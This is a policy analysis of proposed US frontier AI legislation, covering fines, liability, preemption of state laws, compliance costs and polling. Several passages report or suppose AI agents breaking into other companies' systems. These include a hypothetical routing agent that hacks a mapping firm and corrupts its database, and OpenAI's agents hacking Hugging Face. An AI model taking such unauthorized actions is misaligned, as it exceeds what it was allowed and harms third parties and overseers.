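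The Secretary also has to learn of the danger in time, which is unlikely if a developer keeps quiet, as OpenAI did about the German website. These problems are good reasons to test models before anyone publishes their weights and to enforce quick incident reports, but a halt power would be useful despite them because the most capable American models still run mainly on their developers' own systems.

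### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. Assume that releasing a model a week early, before a required check is complete, is worth $50 million, and that the government catches one such breach in ten. Both figures are assumptions. For a fine *F*:

0.1 × F > $50 million

F > $500 million

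The penalties in current laws and bills are far below that. The table assumes one week-long breach and the same one-in-ten chance of detection.

| Text | Maximum civil penalty | Maximum for the week | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million | $300,000 |
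| July FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | $7 million | $700,000 |
| July FRONTIER Act, breach of a halt order | $10 million per violation per day | $70 million | $7 million |

The June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also set its penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner. When SAFE's sponsors announced their outline, they promised civil penalties but gave no amount.

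A prosecutor could charge several violations at once, and bad publicity can cost more than a fine. But ten simultaneous breaches of ordinary duties under the July bill would have an expected cost of only $7 million, so a company that obeyed would be doing so for reasons other than that cost.

The fine for defying a halt order is more effective than the table suggests, because the government would nearly always notice if the developer kept selling a suspended model. Sales of $50 million a week are about $7.1 million a day, so a fine of $10 million a day deters if the chance of detection is above 71%. Secret internal use is harder to detect, so the bill's criminal penalty probably matters more there. An executive who willfully violated an order could personally face up to ten years in prison.

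Congress could raise the ordinary fines or improve detection. If audits and protected employees exposed half of all breaches, a $100 million fine would be enough in the example. Fines based on revenue would also rise as companies grow. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models, which is up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Taking away only the company's profit from the breach would deter very little, because with a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected cost of repaying $50 million is $5 million.

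Under the July bill, the new Under Secretary for AI Security could not collect a fine for a breach of the reporting or auditing duties. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, would have to sue. A state's case would have to pause once the federal government sued over the same violations. That avoids duplicate trials, but a federal administration that favored the developer could sue, settle for a small penalty and leave the state with little to pursue. Congress could require a judge to approve any such settlement after hearing the state's objections.

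### Letting injured people sue

A fine goes to the government, so it does not compensate the victim. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person can recover money by proving that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. A developer that took every reasonable precaution is not liable for negligence, even if its model caused the harm.

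Hashim and colleagues write that SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. They don't mention any need to prove carelessness. If the clause required no such proof, it would resemble *strict liability*, under which the owner of an escaped tiger pays for the harm it does, however good the cage was.

Suppose a courier company tells an AI agent to plan its delivery routes. The agent breaks into a mapping company's system to get traffic data and corrupts its database. The mapping company is offline for three days, spends $1.5 million on repairs and loses $2.5 million in sales.

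A licence might not have prevented the break-in, because testers may never have given the agent a routing task. The $4 million loss is far below the $1 billion in the July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not halt the model unless the break-in revealed a much greater danger. The developer might owe a fine if it failed to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but the mapping company would receive none of it.

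To win a negligence claim, the mapping company would need internal evidence about the developer's tests and monitors. The developer might argue that it did as much as its rivals, or that the courier company gave the agent too much freedom. Many courts also refuse to award lost sales for negligence when the victim suffered no physical damage, and they disagree on whether corrupted data counts as physical damage. If the mapping company had a 30% chance of recovering its repair costs, its claim would be worth $450,000, so it would probably not sue if lawyers and experts cost $1 million.

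The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows some victims to sue, but only over intentional access. A developer that had told its agents not to break into anything could say that it intended no such thing. SAFE's clause would fill this gap. The mapping company would have to show that the developer's model caused the damage and that the action was unintended. If that gave it an 80% chance of recovering the full $4 million, its claim would be worth $3.2 million, well above perhaps $500,000 in costs. (All these chances and costs are assumptions.)

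The clause should specify whose intention counts. Otherwise a developer could avoid liability by arguing that a customer wanted the break-in. It should cover lost sales and corrupted data. It should also limit contracts that pass the cost back to customers, or a developer could make the courier company agree to pay for anything the agent did.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It would have covered some misuse by people, but only when the harm was very large. SAFE's clause instead covers what models do by themselves, so it better fits the incidents of 2026, none of which caused close to a billion dollars in damage.

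Senate negotiators have discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That would settle whether developers owe a duty, but if it worked like ordinary negligence, the mapping company would still have to prove that the developer had been careless. A House Democrat published a separate draft in October to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

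### Slow courts and reluctant insurers

Lawsuits can take many years. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in 1989, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on the punitive damages until 2008. A frontier developer might replace its model many times in that period. Liability can still change behaviour much sooner, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and an insurer may demand better controls before it sells a policy.

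AI is hard to insure because insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and one faulty model could injure thousands of their customers on the same day. The problem looks manageable for moderate accidents. If one agent task in 10 million caused $4 million in damage, the cost would average 40 cents a task, which a developer could add to its prices.

An AI catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and leave the victims unpaid. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of large reactors to buy private insurance, now $500 million per site, and to share the cost of any accident that exceeds this coverage. Together, the insurance and the owners' contributions would provide about $16 billion. But the act also caps the industry's liability. A similar fund for AI would be smaller because there are only about five leading developers.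 If each promised $2 billion, the total would be $10 billion.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that insurance should complement clear liability rather than replace it. They also warn against safe harbours, which shield a company from lawsuits if it follows set rules. Their warning seems right while the rules are so immature. If a developer could avoid paying the mapping company by showing that it had passed last year's test, it would have little reason to look for dangers the test missed.

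### When the powers would start

SAFE's emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. The July FRONTIER Act also has staggered start dates. Its halt power has no delay, the incident-reporting system is due within 180 days, and large developers get a year to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and register.

Models have arrived much faster than that. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. At one release every ten weeks, OpenAI alone would bring out about seven more models during SAFE's 18 months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, released Fable 5 in June and had released Fable 5.2 by November.

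During those months, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would have few legal means of discovering that it was dangerous. Some delay is reasonable. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that some duties in a policy blueprint have to come later than others, because audits and severe-risk tests depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. Incident reports, employee protections and shutdown drills don't need new methods, so SAFE could start those within 90 days and keep the longer wait for government standards. If Congress can't agree on that, it could at least let CAISI demand test results and logs as soon as the halt power takes effect.

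### Staff and money

Licensing requires the most civil servants, because someone has to judge every model. A halt power requires a small technical team that can respond at any hour, and fines require investigators and trial lawyers. Liability requires the fewest government staff, because victims and their lawyers bring most of the cases, so it remains useful if a later administration neglects the regulator.

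Public figures for CAISI's current staff and budget aren't readily available, so outsiders can't tell how far it is from being able to run a licensing system. The $100 million a year in the June draft would be a serious start. It would pay for 200 specialists if each cost $500,000, including computing and secure offices. By the earlier estimate, testing 30 models a year, both before internal use and before release, would take about 52 of them, leaving a reasonable number to investigate incidents and check repairs.

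An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and lawmakers would still have to provide it each year. The July FRONTIER Act makes large developers pay fees, but only to run the register, not to review incidents or prepare halt orders. Congress could extend the fees to that work. If the five largest developers each paid $20 million a year, they would cover the whole $100 million. For a model that earns $50 million a week, $20 million is less than three days' sales.

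## Fitting a federal rule to state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, so Congress has to decide how a federal statute would affect those laws. It can make the federal rule a *floor*, which states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which displaces stricter state laws (preemption).

Whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling for state law can matter more than the federal duty itself. Suppose Congress requires an outside audit every two years, while one state already requires one every year and the other 49 require none. Under a floor, the annual audit continues. Under a ceiling, developers can halve the number of audits. This would hurt people in all fifty states, because a developer usually has one set of safeguards for the whole country, and the annual audit was checking it. If Congress instead required an audit every six months, a ceiling would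 not weaken any existing requirement at first, but it would prevent states from requiring more later.

### The three state laws and how they work

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. CSIS finds that all three laws share a core requirement that developers publish a safety framework, backed by risk assessments and steps to reduce the risks. None of the three requires a developer to be able to shut its models down.

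The state laws differ most on outside audits. Legislators in California and New York considered making developers hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea. Their final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used any. Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues describe the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence about the results, and relies on officials to check that evidence. Singer and colleagues find that much still depends on how California implements the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials sort incident reports. They also conclude that the state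 needs fuller information on serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of all three laws by the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both reports mostly judge the laws' design. The laws have little track record so far, because New York's takes effect only in January 2027 and California has not published its first annual summary of incidents.

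Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack this summer, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already pointed out that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks, so it has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A federal law that copied SB 53 would have the same weaknesses nationwide, and if it also barred states from requiring more, no state could correct them.

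### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

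An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal rule. By late November 2026 it had won no such ruling. It came closest to success in Colorado, where the Justice Department and xAI had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based mainly on notices to the public. The lawsuits may have helped, but Colorado's legislators were already arguing over the act and postponing it before the order. Meanwhile, New York's governor signed the state's frontier law in the same month as the order, and Illinois passed one afterwards.

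In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory would be hard to use against SB 53, because publishing a safety plan doesn't deceive customers.

In a legislative framework of 20 March, the White House (2026) also asked Congress to pass a law barring states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. It asked Congress not to create any new body to write AI rules. Existing agencies have little power over how developers build and test models, so these proposals would have left frontier development mostly unregulated.

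The bills since then have taken less and less from the states.

| Text | State rules it would displace | What states would keep | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Any regulation of AI development, and "undue" burdens on AI use | General laws, zoning, rules for the state's own use of AI | None |
| Great American AI draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models | General laws, lawsuits under common law, rules on using or deploying AI | Three years after enactment |
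| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | The same, plus protections for minors and state purchasing rules | None stated |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Weaker rules on the same subjects | Anything more protective | None stated |
| MONITOR and SAFE | No stronger state law | Stronger state laws | Not applicable |

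The June draft drew the most criticism. A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". The three-year limit on preemption was a real concession, but at one release every ten weeks, OpenAI would put out about fifteen models before the states could act again.

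In December, Hashim and colleagues reported that none of the three current proposals would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Only the bills' sponsors in Congress have made that shift. The White House has not withdrawn its framework, and President Trump could veto a bill that ignores it.

### Why Public Knowledge changed its mind

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft, warning that its preemption clause would stop states from passing even light transparency and evaluation rules. The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the bill and narrowed the clause to the catastrophic risks that the bill itself regulates. The group then supported the July FRONTIER Act, which its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called "the best proposal (so far)" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge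 Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*).

Trahan's office has an obvious interest in crediting its own rewrite, but the explanation is plausible. Garcia's stated reason for backing the bill was that the frontier needs binding rules, but the June draft also had them. The scope of preemption was one of the biggest changes.

The July bill would still stop states from writing new transparency rules for frontier developers, but it would substitute a federal duty for nearly every state requirement it removes. The June draft would have displaced California's training-data law without requiring anything similar. Public Knowledge also signed the September letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the Senate for a federal floor, so it evidently regards the July clause as acceptable but not ideal.

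That clause forbids "new substantive obligations", and a court could read "new" to mean that laws already in force survive. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors meant it to cover existing laws. If Congress returns to this version, it should list those laws in the text or delete "new".

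### The argument for one national rule

The industry's main argument for preempting state AI laws is cost. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and is almost irrelevant to frontier laws. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system has no duties under SB 53, so repealing that law would hardly speed up the purchase.

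A better test is whether a developer can obey all three frontier laws at once.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What would satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required | One document with every item that any of the states lists |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Required | One report with all the required details, sent to each state by the earliest deadline |
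| Outside evaluation | Optional, but disclosed | Optional, but disclosed | Required | The Illinois evaluation, disclosed in the other two |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the RAISE Act | Yes | The stronger protection for all staff |

None of these rows shows a case where obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Developers also do some of the required work anyway. In California, a model card that contains the required information already counts as a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If each state's law added $500,000 a year in legal and filing costs, three states would cost a developer $1.5 million, or 0.0075% of revenue for a company with $20 billion. Fifty such laws would cost $25 million, or 0.125%. This expense would be a nuisance, and a heavier burden for a small laboratory, but it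 is a weak reason to remove a safeguard.

The interstate argument is stronger. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would make the three states' rules a national standard in practice. People in Texas would live under rules that Californians chose. This does Texans little harm while the rules only require companies to publish plans and report accidents. It would matter a great deal if California could stop a company from training or releasing a model, since several of the leading developers are based there. The courts might not prevent one state's rules from affecting the others in this way. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of those farmers work elsewhere. Congress will probably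 have to act if it wants to limit such effects.

Supporters of a single rule also want one expert regulator. CAISI already specialises in testing models, while the California office that receives incident reports spends most of its time on wildfires, floods and earthquakes. But Congress can build up CAISI without weakening the states. If the federal rule were a floor, CAISI could share its test results with state officials, who would then have less need to test models themselves.

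### The argument for state authority

States have passed AI laws, but Congress has not. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees this summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. A federal ceiling is especially risky when Congress moves this slowly, because any mistake in the law would remain until Congress voted again.

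California shows how a state can revise its approach. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, convened a working group on frontier policy, and signed SB 53 a year later. On 18 September 2026, after this summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The state announced its next steps on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

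Recommendations must still be passed into law to be binding. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally take effect in January 2028, still eight months before most of SAFE would apply if SAFE became law in March 2027.

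States also weaken their own laws, as Colorado did in May. A federal floor guards against this, because the federal rule would still apply in a state that repealed its own.

### Drafting the clause

A federal floor needs a test for which state laws exceed it. Trahan's office had released only a summary of the November revision by 29 November, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It isn't always obvious which law protects more. Suppose federal law requires developers to report every loss of control within 72 hours, and a state requires a report within 48 hours but only if someone is hurt. The state's deadline is shorter, but its rule covers fewer incidents. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might strike down the state's, although a developer could easily obey both.

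Federal health-privacy rules handle a similar problem by comparing individual provisions and listing what makes a state's provision "more stringent". An AI statute could more simply let a state keep any duty that a developer can meet without breaking federal law.

If Republicans won't vote for the bill without a ceiling on state rules, Congress could confine the ceiling to approvals and halt orders, where fifty separate decisions could do the most damage. Even then, no state could step in if the Commerce Secretary ignored a dangerous model. A ceiling on state reporting or audit rules would be harder to justify, and it should at least wait until the matching federal duty takes effect. The July FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks. If preemption started on the day the president signed the bill, developers might have no legal duty to have a framework for most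 of that year. The preemption clause should also end automatically if the regulator misses its deadlines or Congress stops funding it, so that states could enforce their own laws again.

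## Deciding whether the rules should bind

What happens to state laws depends on whether Congress passes a federal rule. Congress could instead leave safety to pledges such as the Accord, as some politicians and companies would prefer. A rule *binds* when a company that breaks it faces a legal penalty. A binding rule can still require very little, such as a yearly letter, so two people who both want "regulation" may disagree about nearly everything else.

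### The case for binding rules

The case for binding rules has four premises.

1. Developers do not bear the full cost of a severe failure.
2. Competition punishes a developer that is more careful than its rivals.
3. A company can drop a pledge when keeping it becomes expensive.
4. The public cannot check what a company claims about its own models.

If all four are true, developers will take less care than the public would want, and a legal duty is the obvious remedy.

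**Developers do not bear the full cost.** Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much damage their company does. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points:

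Value to everyone: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Value to a company worth $2 trillion: 0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion

The safeguard's value to society is twice its price, but the company would lose money by buying it. A developer worth $20 billion would have even less reason to buy, because the safeguard would save its shareholders only $20 million.

Lawsuits could make developers pay for moderate accidents without any safety rule, but a court cannot collect $10 trillion from a company worth $2 trillion. Executives would also suffer in a catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but that did not stop OpenAI's executives from dismissing internal warnings before this summer's hacks.

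**Competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage.** Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend six more weeks testing a model. The table shows invented profit figures for one of them.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $1,000 million | $700 million |
| Company skips the tests | $1,200 million | $900 million |

Each company earns $200 million more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn $900 million each, although they would earn more if both tested. A fine of more than $200 million would make testing the better choice regardless of what the rival does, if the government were certain to impose it.

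The argument that customers reward careful companies applies mainly to safeguards that protect those customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument at the signing of the Accord, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". A bank will probably pay more for a model that rarely makes mistakes in its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers. Developers also behave as if competition limits how cautious they can be. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in AI research, while its chief executive recommends that everyone wait at least 60. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expects public shareholders to make caution harder.

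**A company can drop a pledge.** Schiff argues that "unenforceable voluntary commitments and self-regulation will not cut it", and points to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. The 2023 commitments support him up to a point, since the average company had public evidence of keeping only about half of them. Presidents sometimes leave laws unenforced too, as a defender of pledges can point out, but a later president can start enforcing them without asking the companies to agree again.

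**The public cannot check developers' safeguards.** Around the time California passed SB 53, outsiders disagreed about whether any model had crossed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. *SB 53 FAQs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have done so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Customers have little chance of judging a model's safeguards if specialists can't agree on how much computing went into it.

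Outside researchers can test a released model, so the public isn't helpless, but they can't test one that stays inside the company. This premise also supports only a duty to disclose, not a duty to meet a safety standard. Disclosures still need to meet some minimum quality. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about superintelligence.

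### The case against

Opponents of binding rules rely on five premises, and many of them accept only some of these.

1. Nobody yet knows which rules work.
2. Compliance costs protect large firms from new rivals.
3. Delay helps China.
4. Companies can capture a regulator, and politicians can misuse one.
5. Existing law and reputation already discipline developers.

The evidence for the first is good. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on statistical certification, finds that no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to check that a system meets that limit. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for specifying companies' governance and oversight processes in detail. It also notes that the Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models are generic, so a business that adapts a model may learn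 little about the risks of its own use.

Bullock's best reply is that Congress should start building the expertise to regulate AI before it knows exactly which rules it will need. He argues that AI might create extremely serious national security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. The federal government would then have to act, because no state has comparable expertise or resources. Building the necessary expertise takes longer than a few months.

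This is a strong argument for funding CAISI and requiring incident reports, which would help officials learn what works. It is a much weaker argument for setting a numerical safety limit today. Officials can easily correct a reporting form as they learn, but a badly chosen limit could keep useful products off the market for years.

### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

The EU should be the best source of evidence on cost, but its record is still too short to judge by. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission was to begin enforcing them only a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The figures in the public debate are still mostly forecasts.

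Opponents often quote two of these forecasts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both: complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the EU had written its duties for general-purpose models, and neither figure describes a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, reports estimates that frontier training programmes in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. €400,000 is about 0.1% of the cost of a $500 million programme.

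The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated what the strictest duties then under discussion would cost for large general-purpose models. For models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, it put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $350,000 to $6.7 million for a $500 million programme. The Future Society was urging the EU to adopt stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, and it made the forecast before anyone had to comply.

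AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* calls forecasts of this kind "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that a California privacy rule and a federal rule would require. According to the LessWrong version of the study, the models' estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones. Officials may underestimate the work, or chatbots may overestimate it. Only records of the hours companies actually spent could settle the matter, so a federal law should require regulators to collect them from the first year.

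A moderate cost can still hurt small developers. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the EU draft's heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies, which leaves open how smaller ones would meet them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) adds that high costs give companies a reason to seek ways around the EU AI Act.

The usual answer is to set a high threshold. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a training run at the California threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than an early start-up can afford. Brookings expects the law's heavier duties to apply to about five to eight companies. A threshold does less to help a well-funded challenger that has just trained its first frontier model, and delay probably matters more to that company than paperwork. If its sales are $50 million a week, as earlier examples assumed, losing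 one week costs over seven times The Future Society's highest cost figure. A drafter worried about competition should therefore put more effort into speeding up decisions than into shortening forms.

### Delay and China

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Schiff, who wants binding rules, also warns against losing ground to China. They disagree about how much delay a safety rule causes and how much delay the United States can tolerate.

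The best measurements suggest that China still trails the United States in AI. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, though that estimate is nearly a year old and the gap may have changed. More than a third of Americans think China already leads, according to a Pew survey described in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026).

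With a seven-month lead, the kind of delay matters more than its length. If every American model spends four weeks in testing before release while its developer keeps working on the next one, the lead in released models falls to about six months and stays there. A rule that slows the research itself does more damage each year. If American research ran 10% slower, developers would make 10.8 months of progress in a year, and the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year:

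7 ÷ 1.2 = about 5.8 years until the lead is gone

If research ran at half speed, the lead would last 14 months. Both calculations assume that Chinese developers keep their pace. They would probably slow down somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to learn from.

The risk of losing the lead to China is a weak argument against incident reports, audits and short tests before release, but a much stronger one against a long wait before developers may use new models for research, or a cap on how fast capabilities grow. A supporter of such a cap has to argue that losing control of AI would be worse than losing the lead, or that China would agree to a similar limit. I find the first argument plausible for fully automated research, but it depends on a judgement about danger that no test can yet settle.

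Little evidence suggests that existing safety duties have delayed releases. California's law has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI has still released a major model about every ten weeks. This is weak evidence that stricter rules would be harmless, because California's law requires so little. In one of the best-known European delays, Apple held back AI features in 2024, citing a competition law rather than a safety law.

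The clearest American cases in 2026, the delays to GPT-5.6 and Astra and the withdrawal of Fable 5, happened without a safety statute. Keeping the rules voluntary did not protect developers from delays and made those delays harder to predict.

### Capture, politics and reputation

Regulators sometimes end up protecting the companies they regulate. From 1950 to 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled domestic airline business and granted none. A licensing office for AI could treat new developers the same way, particularly if its staff hoped to work for established ones.

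The risk of regulatory capture is a good argument against giving officials wide discretion over who may sell a model. A duty to report stolen weights within 72 hours gives companies much less to gain from influencing officials, because the same deadline applies to everyone. An agency can also fail because its leaders lose interest. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would make frontier safety a priority under Secretary Lutnick, who has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still supports passing a law, because a later secretary could use the powers.

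The danger of political misuse is just as real, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. But the administration used existing powers in that dispute, so refusing to pass a safety law would not have prevented it.

Public ownership would make the conflict worse. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Sen. Sanders wants a public fund to hold 50% of major AI firms, and that President Trump planned to discuss government stakes with the companies. A government that owned half of a developer would lose money whenever its regulator delayed a release. If Congress approves such stakes, it should separate the officials who manage them from those who judge safety.

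The last premise, that reputation and existing law are enough, looks weakest for catastrophic risks. Existing law can punish a false claim or compensate a victim, but it rarely requires testing before harm occurs. Reputational damage has not obviously hurt the leading developers. Basu reports that in late September, two months after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors may have judged that the company had fixed the problem, or that the harm to other companies would cost OpenAI little.

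### What the public wants

Polls in autumn 2026 found large majorities for more regulation, including among Republicans. But a question that mentions only safety will attract more support than one that also mentions what might be given up for it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring support for binding rules. In it, 86% favoured "requiring" AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the same poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. Many people evidently want both, and they did not have to choose between them in those two questions.

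In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that made people choose, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The online poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of three points. It also found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, with the rest unsure or not answering.

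Support seems to weaken when the question mentions the possibility of falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

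The parties' voters differ less on the general question.

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.
- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. Navigator is a progressive polling project.
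- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI.

These polls support some kind of binding duty, but they don't establish which one Congress should choose. The "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's question could come from a government office or a private verifier. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry, which supports the case for verifiers more than for government testers.

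It is also unclear how many people would choose a candidate based on AI policy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but voters with that preference may still choose a candidate because of food prices. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who warns about extreme risks, thinks AI is not most Americans' top concern and should not be.

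### Who wants binding rules

President Trump and David Sacks favour the Accord's self-policing, and Trump has promised not to stifle AI. They leave room for government pressure, as the review of GPT-5.6 showed, but neither has asked Congress to require safety tests. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters in June that he opposes "any form of preventing innovation in America". He supports overriding state laws and looks to Guthrie's committee for AI legislation.

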